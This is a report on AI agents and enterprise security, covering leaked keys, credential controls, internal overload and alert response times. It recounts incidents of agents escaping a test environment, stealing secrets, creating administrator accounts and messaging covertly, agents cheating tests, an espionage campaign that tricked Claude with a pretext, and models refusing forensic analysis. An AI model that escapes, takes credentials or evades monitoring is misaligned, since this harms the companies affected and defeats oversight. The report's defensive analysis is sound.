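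The researchers then warned the owners. Two weeks later, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Anyone who copied a key before it was deleted from the page can still use it, and web archives may have copies too, but some companies probably thought that deleting it was enough. After about six months, 660 of the 1,175 keys the researchers could test still worked, and some owners seem to have put deleted keys back on their websites by accident.

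An intruder already inside a company can expect to find more credentials in its code than an outsider can. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Programmers are presumably more careful with code they expect strangers to read.

### Why service accounts are the weak point

Many of these keys belong to service accounts. If a company has 40 small internal services and each calls five others with a separate credential, those calls alone require 200 credentials. Build systems, backups, monitoring tools and AI agents need more. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

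Security companies publish estimates of the ratio of machine identities to human ones. These estimates depend heavily on what the vendor counts as an identity and which customers it asks, so they are a poor guide to any particular company. A company can count its own service accounts, and being unable to list them is a more urgent problem than its ratio.

A service account also tends to have more access than it needs. When a program fails for lack of permission, an engineer may well give it broad access to get it working, and nobody has a reason to remove that access later. The 119 GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found opened 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. The average was about 82 repositories per key, but one key opened 3,496 and some opened none. Not all of these keys belonged to service accounts, but they show how much access a single software credential can give.

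Owners don't always know how much access their keys give. One of the keys belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters that many manufacturers build into drones and toys. The developer told the researchers that the key could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access. Anyone with a copy of the key could have altered the software before it reached the manufacturers.

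Service accounts are used by software, often at night with nobody present to approve a login prompt on a phone. Companies therefore exempt these accounts from the second factor they require of employees, so an attacker needs only the key to log in.

Changing the key regularly would help, but GitGuardian says teams avoid it because they fear outages. To replace a key safely, engineers have to find every program that uses it, because any program they miss stops working. Engineers also have an incentive to leave keys alone, since they would be blamed immediately if a change broke, say, the billing system, but probably not if a thief used an old key years later.

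Two episodes from the Hugging Face break-in show how much a credential's permissions matter. In one, an agent on a compromised worker used the worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool. That secret let the agent list about 54 clusters and other destinations and gave it administrator-level read access to an inventory of one cluster. In the other, an agent got temporary credentials for a different worker. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its wider requests, including those for stored secrets. Both agents had valid credentials, but the second got much less from them because their permissions were limited.

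### What each remedy removes

No single control deals with guessed passwords, reused passwords and stray keys all at once.

| Control | Guessed password | Password leaked elsewhere | Key found in a file or log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockout or rate limit | Strong for each account, weak for the whole company | Little effect | No effect |
| Code from a phone | Attacker also needs the code | Attacker also needs the code | No effect, since programs have no phone |
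| Passkey | No password to guess | No password to reuse | No effect |
| Short-lived credential | No effect | No effect | Key soon stops working |
| Credential bound to a device | Nothing to guess | Nothing to reuse | Copy does not work elsewhere |

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the employee's phone, laptop or security key. To log in, the device proves that it holds the key without sending it. The proof is valid only for the real website's name, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. Codes from a phone lack this protection because a fake page can pass them on to the real site. Attackers have also got past simple approval prompts by sending employees one request after another until somebody approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts a prompt that asks the user only to compare two codes and approve.

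Passkeys protect only the login, so an attacker who steals the token that the employee receives afterwards doesn't need the passkey. Many services also let users copy passkeys between their devices for convenience, so the key can leave the hardware. NIST requires keys that cannot leave the hardware for its highest level of assurance. A company that keeps password login as a backup still has passwords for attackers to guess.

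The software that checks a second factor can also have flaws. In a May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that criminals had very probably used AI to find a zero-day that bypassed the second factor in a popular system administration tool. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, which may have prevented a mass attack. To use the flaw, the criminals would still have needed valid credentials.

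Short-lived credentials suit programs better than passkeys. If a service account gets a new key every hour, a key that a programmer accidentally publishes is useless by the next day, even if nobody notices the mistake. This would make most of the four-year-old secrets GitGuardian found harmless. It also avoids much of the fear of rotation, because the programs must be built to fetch new keys from the start.

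In one of its cases, Unit 42 recorded a new command every ten or eleven seconds. At that pace, an agent could run about 340 commands before a one-hour key expired. Short lifetimes also offer little protection if an attacker can issue new credentials. OpenAI's agents stole the signing key that its package store used to approve administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a copy of the key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves.

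Binding a credential to a device means storing its key in hardware that can use the key but never releases it. A copied configuration file or log then contains nothing an intruder can use on another machine. But an intruder who controls the machine, for example through malware on an employee's laptop, can still make the hardware use the key. The protection also depends on how the company adds new devices. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents used stolen VPN credentials to enrol an outside machine in the company's VPN, which got them past the network restrictions around the code repositories.

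For a company's own agents, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* examines a design in which a separate vault holds the keys and the model never receives them. The agent therefore can't paste a key into a log or give it to an outsider. A hijacked agent could still get the vault to make a harmful request, and the result would depend on the permissions the company gave the agent's account.

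## Denial of service from inside the network

Permissions determine which requests an agent can make, but they rarely limit how many. An agent with permission to read the wiki can usually send it thousands of read requests a minute, all of them authorized. If the wiki can't keep up, employees get error messages, and the agent has caused a denial of service without using a stolen credential or exploiting a software flaw.

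### How a service runs out of capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how suddenly this can happen. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time. If the server can handle μ requests a second on average and λ arrive, the mean time a request spends in the system, including waiting, is

1/(μ − λ)

This works only while λ is below μ. A service with a capacity of 100 requests a second gives these results:

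| Requests arriving per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number of requests in the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 1 |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 4 |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Response time increases tenfold as traffic rises from 50 to 95 requests a second, and then fivefold as traffic reaches 99. A service can run well for years and then become unusable after a small increase in traffic.

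Engineers often size an internal service for the number of employees who will use it, because they know that number. Suppose 400 employees each send a request every 20 seconds at the busiest time of day. That makes 20 requests a second, so a service that can handle 100 has five times the capacity they need. Then ten agents start a bulk search, each sending 7.5 requests a second. The total rises to 95 requests a second, and the mean response time rises from 12.5 milliseconds to 200. An eleventh agent brings the total to 102.5, so the queue grows by 2.5 requests a second. After an hour it holds 9,000 requests, and a new one waits 90 seconds.

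Each of these agents sends as many requests as 150 employees. The engineers didn't limit how much each person or program could request, because no single employee could have sent enough requests to overload the system.

The example assumes that the agents keep sending requests at the same rate no matter how slow the service gets. An agent that waits for each reply before sending the next request slows down with the service, so ten such agents never have more than ten requests in the queue. Overload is more likely when agents send many requests in parallel, or when callers stop waiting and resend the same request.

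### Retries

Most programs automatically retry a failed request. This is sensible if the fault lasts a fraction of a second, but adds work if the request failed because the service was already too busy.

Suppose the same service normally receives 80 requests a second, and a one-minute spike leaves it with a long queue. Callers give up after a few seconds and resend their requests, while the server still works through the ones they abandoned. If callers send every request twice, the service receives 160 a second even after the spike ends. It can handle only 100, so replies stay late and callers keep resending. The overload can continue until somebody blocks traffic or turns off the retries.

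*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the term metastable failure for a temporary failure whose effect continues after its cause has gone, and gives this kind of retry storm as a common example. Such failures are rare, but they account for a surprising number of well-known cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon and Google, in which retries helped sustain more than half of the failures.

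Retries also multiply when services call one another. If three services in a chain each make up to four attempts at the next one, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts at the end of the chain. The service at the end is often a database that many others share.

Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, measured the effect on a small application in Amazon's cloud. They raised the request rate by 200%. The part of the application that received requests adapted almost at once, but the database took nearly 20 minutes to add enough capacity. Meanwhile, the average delay rose by as much as 2,000%. With retries turned off, the extra delay disappeared. In a second application, turning retries off also slightly reduced the share of rejected requests, from 5% to 4%, so retries during a long overload were adding delay and helping almost no requests succeed.

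### How one failure spreads

An overloaded service also affects the services that depend on it. Losing services that check logins and permissions does the most damage, because nearly everything else has to call them.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had an outage of this kind on 12 September 2025. A bug made its dashboard, where customers change their settings, call an internal service many times instead of once. According to Cloudflare (2025), the calls coincided with an update to the service and overwhelmed it. The service helped authorise requests to Cloudflare's other APIs, so those began returning errors too.

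Engineers gave the service more resources, and within 20 minutes the APIs were 98% available, but the dashboard still didn't work. When they restarted the service, everybody's dashboard tried to log in again at the same time, which destabilised it once more. An attempted repair made things worse, and full recovery took 75 minutes. Cloudflare concluded it had given the service too little capacity for such spikes. The caller was a trusted program written by Cloudflare and no AI agent was involved, but an agent stuck in a loop could have had much the same effect.

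A longer outage hit GitHub on 17 August 2026. GitHub (2026) explains in its availability report for that month that traffic to one data centre reached a new peak and a component there failed to add capacity. The overload spread to the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and then to the shared system that checks who is making each request. Many products failed because they all used that check. At the worst point, around 20% of web and API requests returned errors, according to Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code*.

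Most of GitHub recovered within a few hours, but its AI coding assistant, Copilot, took longer. A bug in VS Code, a widely used program for writing code, made a failed request for a login token trigger several new ones. Techzine reports that the service issuing those tokens, which normally received 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, was receiving between 70,000 and 100,000. Engineers had to block some of the requests and let the traffic back in gradually.

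AI agents probably contributed to the growth in GitHub's load before this outage. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026) attributes unprecedented growth at GitHub to developers' use of agents. In October 2025, the company began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it had decided that it needed to prepare for thirty times its scale at the time. But GitHub blames the outage on its own failure to add capacity in time, and does not name agents as the cause. Techzine adds that scraping, or automated bulk downloading, hampered the recovery, but does not identify who was doing it.

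GitHub is a public service with engineers who plan for growth. The owner of an internal wiki is less likely to have a capacity plan, and may not know that another department has just started using agents.

### The package store

An outage of OpenAI's package store is the clearest public case of agents overloading an internal service. Agents that had broken into the store used it heavily from 26 June 2026, partly to exchange messages. The store became unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI attributes the outage to sustained, high-volume activity by the agents.

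A rebuilt store came online shortly after 1 a.m. UTC on 6 July, a little over a day later. While trying to restore the old one, responders had found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had administrator access. The outage led them to discover a break-in that had been going on for more than a week.

The overload was almost certainly an accident. The agents depended on the store to communicate, and when they took it down, they lost the access they had gained.

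A quota per caller might not have prevented it, because many of the agents' workloads shared a credential, so the store could not use it to tell them apart. If OpenAI had set the quota for that credential at what one agent needs, the quota would have blocked nearly all of them. A quota large enough for all of them would have let a few busy agents use up most of it. Quotas per caller require separate accounts, which companies usually create for security reasons and often skip for convenience.

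OpenAI's account doesn't include the store's capacity or the number of requests it received, so the size of the overload is unknown. Messages alone probably didn't cause it. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days on the board that agents set up after the rebuild, or roughly one every six seconds, which even a modest server can handle. If the earlier period was similar, most of the load came from something else, perhaps agents checking for new messages or probing the store for weaknesses. METR focused on events after 7 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so the explanation of the outage comes only from OpenAI.

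### Locked accounts

A control against password guessing can itself cause a denial of service. A lockout that stops a guesser also keeps out the account's owner.

If the earlier company with 20,000 accounts locks each account at the tenth wrong password, an attacker can lock out every employee with 200,000 wrong passwords. At 100 attempts a second, that takes about 33 minutes. The attacker can get the account names from the staff directory. If the help desk needs five minutes to unlock each account, it has 1,667 hours of work, and its own staff may be locked out as well.

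An agent could do the same by accident on a smaller scale. If an administrator changes the password of a service account and an agent still has the old one, the agent might try it ten times in a few seconds and lock the account. Every other program that uses the account would then stop working too, which could include the backups and the build system.

The company could make the lock temporary, but that would help attackers guess passwords. If each lock lasts 15 minutes, an attacker can make about 960 guesses a day at each account, or 19.2 million across the company. Against random 20-bit passwords, this would find about 18 passwords a day. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch the total number of guesses across the company and block the source early.

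It is usually better to count failed logins by source as well as by account, so that the company can block the machine sending wrong passwords while the employee continues to log in from her own laptop. This works less well when an intruder controls many machines, or when all internal traffic appears to come from one shared gateway. Passkeys avoid more of the problem, since an employee who uses one can still log in when her password is locked, as long as the company has set the lock to disable only the password and not the whole account.

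### Budgets

Companies rent much of their computing and pay for what they use. Many rented services add capacity automatically when demand rises, so an overload may raise the company's bill instead of taking the service down. This is sometimes called denial of wallet.

Tavori and colleagues found that retries alone could cause it. At the peak of their first experiment, the cost of the part that received requests rose by up to 2,000%. The retry traffic also made the database look busier than it was, so it scaled up to about 20% more capacity than it needed. Such extra capacity can be billed for hours or days. Amazon's oldest retry policy cost more than ten times as much as the policy the researchers proposed, and it rejected slightly more requests (19.8% compared with 18.8%).

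AI agents add another metered cost, because companies pay for the text that a model generates. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) showed that an outsider who controls one of an agent's tools can make the agent do far more work than its task requires. Across six models, the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times, and the smallest increase measured was about 65 times.

The agents still finished their tasks. One model did so in 96.2% of queries, compared with 98.1% without the manipulation. Checking for wrong answers would therefore reveal very little, and the standard filters and monitors the researchers tried seldom detected the attack. The extra work also occupied much of the memory on the processors running the model, so other jobs on the same machines could slow down. The researchers tested the attack in a simulator, using models that companies can run themselves, and a commercial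 provider's limits might stop such a task sooner.

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000 tasks a day at two cents each. That costs about $600 a month, and the company has a monthly budget of $1,000. If every task became 658 times as expensive, the agents would use up the budget in less than two hours. Even at 65 times, it would last only about 18 hours.

### Accident and intent

There is little evidence that agents deliberately overload internal services. The outages at Cloudflare and GitHub were capacity failures, and the agents at OpenAI disrupted the store by overusing it. METR found agents that volunteered to take down running programs, but those programs were the targets in the agents' own tests, and the agents were trying to learn whether easier versions would replace them. The disruption was deliberate, but it was very small in scale and was a way of cheating.

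Attackers may also have little use for overload. An intruder who floods a service attracts attention and can lose access to it. To stop a company from working, he can encrypt or delete its data, as the JADEPUFFER agent did, and then demand a ransom. Overload seems more useful for keeping the security team busy, or locked out, during another part of an attack.

Deliberate cases would also be hard to recognise. Cloudflare had trouble distinguishing retries from new requests even though the traffic came from its own dashboard, and said the next day that it was adding labels to tell them apart. A log of a sudden increase in requests from a service account doesn't show the reason for it, so companies may have recorded some attacks as ordinary outages.

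### Quotas and their costs

The remedies are the same whether or not the overload is intentional. All of them refuse or delay some requests, including some legitimate ones.

A quota per caller prevents one agent from using all of a service's capacity, but the right quota is hard to choose. Suppose 50 programs share a service that can handle 100 requests a second. If each program can send two a second, together they can't exceed the capacity, but a program with a sudden burst of work has to wait even when the others are idle. If each can send ten, the bursts get through, but ten busy programs can use up the capacity.

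GitHub has had trouble with such limits several times:

- In September 2025 a fault in a rate limiter refused every request it handled and disrupted most Copilot features for 25 minutes, as GitHub (2025) reported.
- In February 2026 limits on one AI model were too low for the actual demand, and about half of the affected users saw their agents fail, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026).
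- In August 2026 a limit meant to protect the service covered more traffic than intended. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) says that it delayed every new cloud agent job for 52 minutes, though no jobs were lost.

These disruptions were short and much milder than the outage of 17 August. Setting limits during an emergency is harder. On 26 August a burst of traffic overloaded a GitHub database that had no automatic way to reduce the load, so engineers had to slow the incoming work by hand. GitHub says the engineers first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully.

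Load shedding means refusing less important requests so that the important ones succeed. GitHub (2026) said in its report for June 2026 that it was testing this on 5% of its real traffic, dropping low-priority database queries when the database was under stress. Refusing some work can increase the total that gets done. With new overload protection for its code storage, GitHub served 6.4% more traffic and cut the longest delays by 78%.

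Companies often give their agents low priority because most agent jobs can wait and employees trying to log in can't. On busy days, services then refuse the agents' requests first, and the agents' work fails. An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same data, which moves the load to a different service. Including a retry time in the refusal should help if the agent obeys it.

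Engineers can limit retries by making programs wait longer after each failure, adding random delays, and capping retries as a share of all requests. After the August outages, GitHub began applying consistent retry limits and budgets between its services. Tavori and colleagues argue that these measures are designed for brief faults and don't work well in a long overload. Their system, RetryGuard, turns retries off while failures stay high but still lets each request through once. In their tests, this reduced the retry storm by 98% without raising the share of rejected requests.

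Such caps apply to retries that a program makes automatically. If an agent's request fails and the agent writes a different command to fetch the same page, the service receives what looks like a new request. A company with many agents therefore needs quotas as well as retry limits.

Companies can give critical systems their own capacity. Cloudflare's customers' websites stayed online during the September outage because Cloudflare runs the systems that carry web traffic separately from those that change settings. GitHub (2026) reported that a traffic spike in December 2025, mostly on search pages, did not affect logged-in users.

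Giving staff and agents separate halves of a shared service stops the agents from slowing down the staff, but it makes the service slower for both on a normal day. Suppose the shared service can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. By the queue formula, its mean time is 50 milliseconds. After the split, each half can handle 50 requests per second and receives 40, so the mean time doubles to 1/(50 − 40) seconds, or 100 milliseconds. To get the old speed back, the company has to buy more capacity, some of which will usually be idle.

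A spending limit on the whole budget can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. In the example with 1,000 tasks a day, a hard cap of $1,000 would stop the losses after two hours, but it would also stop every agent for the rest of the month. A cap of 20 cents per task, ten times the normal cost, would limit spending to $200 a day at worst. The company would then have five days to find the problem before spending reached $1,000, though it would lose any legitimate task that needed more than 20 cents.

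## Detection and response at human speed

A quota can slow an agent down, but somebody still has to notice the agent and cut off its access. In a large company, a security operations team does this. Its analysts work in shifts and read alerts, which monitoring software produces when something in the logs looks wrong.

### One alert, minute by minute

Suppose an intruder has stolen the credential for a backup program's service account. At 02:14 he uses it to log in to a file server from a machine the backup program never uses, and the server records the login.

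Every few minutes the server sends its log to a central store, where a program checks new entries against a list of rules. A service account has logged in from an unfamiliar machine, which matches one of the rules, so the program creates an alert. The night analyst has six other alerts to deal with first, at about five minutes each. She then has to find out what the account does, who owns it, and whether somebody moved the backups to a new machine last week. Disabling the account would stop the night's backups, and she isn't authorized to do that alone, so she phones the engineer responsible, who is asleep. Once he agrees, she disables the account and ends its open sessions.

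| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server sends its log to the central store | 3 | 02:17 |
| Rule runs and creates the alert | 3 | 02:20 |
| Alert waits in the queue | 30 | 02:50 |
| Analyst investigates | 20 | 03:10 |
| Analyst reaches the engineer and gets his approval | 25 | 03:35 |
| Analyst disables the account and ends its sessions | 5 | 03:40 |

The whole process takes 86 minutes. Faster computers would barely help, because 75 of those minutes are spent on the queue, the investigation and the phone call. In one of its cases, Unit 42 recorded a new command every ten or eleven seconds. At that pace, an agent would run about 490 commands in 86 minutes.

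These times are invented, and a well-staffed team would be quicker. But a queue of alerts behaves much like a queue of requests at a busy server. By the same formula, an analyst who can handle 12 alerts an hour and receives 9 finishes each one an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. If an agent sets off two more alerts an hour, that average triples to an hour.

Some alerts never reach an analyst. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network monitoring software, describes alarms that go to a console nobody watches, an email folder 4,000 messages deep, or a channel somebody muted during the last flood of alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, found that the evidence was often in the logs, but the victims' staff had to piece it together from several unconnected sources during the attack. Many organisations were running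 50 or more security products.

### What counts as normal

Simple detection rules look for things known to be bad, such as an address that attackers have used before, but attackers can easily change addresses. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, therefore advises companies to look for behaviour that departs from an established baseline, such as unusual bulk requests to an API (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

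To build a baseline, software records for several weeks which machines each account uses, at what hours, and how much it reads. Suppose an accounting program reads 200 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If the software raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, the limit is 290 files an hour. An intruder's agent that reads 5,000 files an hour through this account passes that limit within four minutes.

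Suppose the company also has an AI agent that answers staff questions. It reads 3,000 files an hour on average, but some questions need far more reading than others, so the standard deviation is 2,000 and the limit is 9,000. An intruder who takes over the agent's account can read 5,000 files an hour on top of its usual work without triggering an alert.

Lowering the limit produces more false alerts. If activity followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of ordinary hours would exceed three standard deviations. A company that watches 500 accounts around the clock would get about 16 false alerts a day at that limit, and more than 270 at two standard deviations. Real activity has more extremes than a bell curve, so both figures are probably too low. A baseline also treats whatever happened during the learning period as normal, including any overstepping by an agent.

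Companies' own AI agents now cause many of the alerts. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) cites data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that, in the first quarter of 2026, AI agents on its customers' machines set off detection leads, or signs worth checking, at 2.5 times the rate of people. A lead isn't proof of anything risky. An agent repairing a broken program may have good reason to read configuration files and retry a failed login, but an intruder's agent does the same things.

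Some attackers do not try to blend in with normal activity. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that used stolen access to AI services and made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. Almost any baseline would catch that, but the attacker had probably made all the requests before an analyst opened the alert.

### Breakout time and dwell time

Security companies publish several measures of how fast intruders move. They are easy to confuse because each covers the time between different events.

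CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The average can include only intrusions in which the attacker reached another system, so it leaves out those stopped on the first machine. In the backup example, an intruder with the average breakout time would have reached another system at 02:43, while the alert was still in the queue.

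Unit 42 measures the time from first access to data theft. Palo Alto Networks reports a time of 72 minutes for "the fastest cases". SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* specifies that this figure applies to the fastest 25% of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier. The cases date from October 2024 to September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). At 72 minutes, the backup intruder would have had the data by 03:26, while the analyst was still trying to reach the engineer.

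Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Google Cloud attributes most of the increase to these two kinds of intrusion. The overall median has still fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel. Companies that found the intruder themselves took a median of nine days, compared with 25 when someone outside the company told them, longform.social reports.

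Fourteen days is about 700 times the average breakout time. In a typical Mandiant case, then, the main problem was that nobody recognised the intrusion for most of those two weeks, not that analysts were slow. Cutting the 86 minutes to ten would help only when an alert exists and somebody takes it seriously. Kutscher adds that some intruders stay for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can't work out how the break-in happened.

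All these figures come from vendors' own caseloads, which over-represent companies that bought a particular product or needed outside help. None of them isolates the effect of AI. Some of the acceleration clearly comes from cooperation between criminals, which doesn't require a language model. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second gang, and the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in.

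MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that the term applies to only a very small share of attacks. Criminals can already buy almost everything as a service, including access to company networks, and MalwareTech considers most of these services cheaper and more effective than building the same thing with AI. People can also attack very quickly without AI agents. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees while posing as IT staff, and reports an intrusion that went from account takeover to data theft in less than five minutes.

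Kutscher attributes the vast majority of 2025 breaches to ordinary human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI. That was a reasonable reading of the 2025 cases, but the agent-run intrusions at Hugging Face and in the PaperCut campaign came later. Future figures will also need careful comparison, because CrowdStrike's August 2026 threat hunting report includes automated attacks, whereas earlier editions counted only those with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). A later average could therefore look faster even if no attacker had sped up.

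### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one of the first documented campaigns in which agents did most of the work. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences.

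Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, where the attackers took data from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The attackers also had to wait for a person to decide, as the analyst in the backup example did, but their operator had a summary from Claude and presumably didn't worry much about breaking the victim's systems.

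At the peak of the attack, Claude made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anthropic's announcement originally said thousands of requests per second, which would be roughly a thousand times faster. Anthropic corrected it on 14 November 2025. A defender who watches for a spike of thousands of requests per second won't see one in an attack like this, and a few requests per second is unremarkable for a busy service account.

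Claude also hindered the operation by frequently overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Trying an invented credential also leaves a failed login in the victim's log, so a model's mistakes can harm criminals more than Carlini and colleagues had argued when they described the harm as small.

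Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to search their own logs, and security researchers criticised it for that at the time. It inferred the AI's 80–90% share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests but didn't show the calculation. It's also unclear what this is a share of, since a thousand routine checks and one choice of target can't easily be counted in the same unit. Anthropic also sells the model, and it ends its report by urging security teams to try AI for defence. Its statement that the model invented credentials is easier to believe, because it makes the product look worse.

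Anthropic does not report whether any victim noticed the intruders unaided. Its investigation took ten days, during which it banned accounts as it found them. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had disrupted a series of other operations by suspected state groups, criminals and people with political motives over the previous six months.

### Three weekend alerts at OpenAI

An alert does little good if the people who read it decide to carry on. OpenAI received three alerts in the weeks around its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and its technical report records what staff decided each time. Before those alerts, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

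On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator access to the package store, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The failure was in that decision, since the monitoring and the investigation had both worked.

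The alert of 5 July followed the store's outage. This time responders found the break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

On 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later.

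| Time (UTC), 19 July | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the task it was originally given |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

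Responders deleted the administrator account about eight hours after the agent had created it. OpenAI doesn't explain what happened in the hours between the alert and the shutdown. All three alerts came on weekends, one of them the day after Independence Day, though OpenAI does not blame staffing. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so no independent reviewer has published an examination of the responders' decisions.

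OpenAI also didn't realise at first that the intruder it was investigating was its own. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to have the system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the system pages them at any hour for the most severe cases. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. Under these limits, staff would have paused the tests of 19 July by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

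The new default probably matters more than the faster paging. In June, somebody had to justify stopping the test, whereas staff now have to justify letting one continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

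### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages one every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, Saturday 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, by the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A person could keep up that pace for a few minutes, but not for four and a half days. The agents used most of their 3,779 actions on the first day to leave OpenAI's test environment and set up communications, rather than to attack Hugging Face.

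Hugging Face uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and the company says that connecting these signals exposed the break-in. According to the later timeline, several layers of monitoring had produced signals, but nothing raised their priority enough. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the AI system connected the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. Meanwhile, the agents had most of a weekend inside the network. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

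An analyst who spent one minute on each of the agents' 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or about 37 working days, to read through them. Hugging Face instead gave the logs to AI models to work out what the agents had done, but Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish somebody studying an attack from somebody carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The company says that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that it kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

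The model also found stolen secrets that an ordinary search would have missed, because the agents had scrambled much of the data they took. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A company relying on that search would have left the other three-quarters of those credentials working.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say how much the analysis cost, but the cost of AI triage is easy to estimate. Suppose a company gets 50,000 alerts a day. Analysts who spent five minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours a day, or about 520 people on eight-hour shifts. If a model checks each alert for two cents, the bill is $1,000 a day. If it passes 1% of the alerts to people, five or six analysts can review them. Even a model that cost ten times as much would be far cheaper than 520 analysts, so the price matters much less than how many real attacks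 the model dismisses.

Companies without such a model have often read only the alerts marked as serious. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising a study of 25 million alerts, reports that about 1% of low-priority alerts were confirmed compromises. It says this amounts to about one missed breach a week at a company with 50,000 alerts a day. These figures are inconsistent, because even if only 10,000 of those alerts were low-priority, 1% would be 100 a day. Many alerts may concern the same intrusion, but the 1% is better treated as a reason not to ignore minor alerts than as a measured rate of attacks.

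### Failures leave evidence

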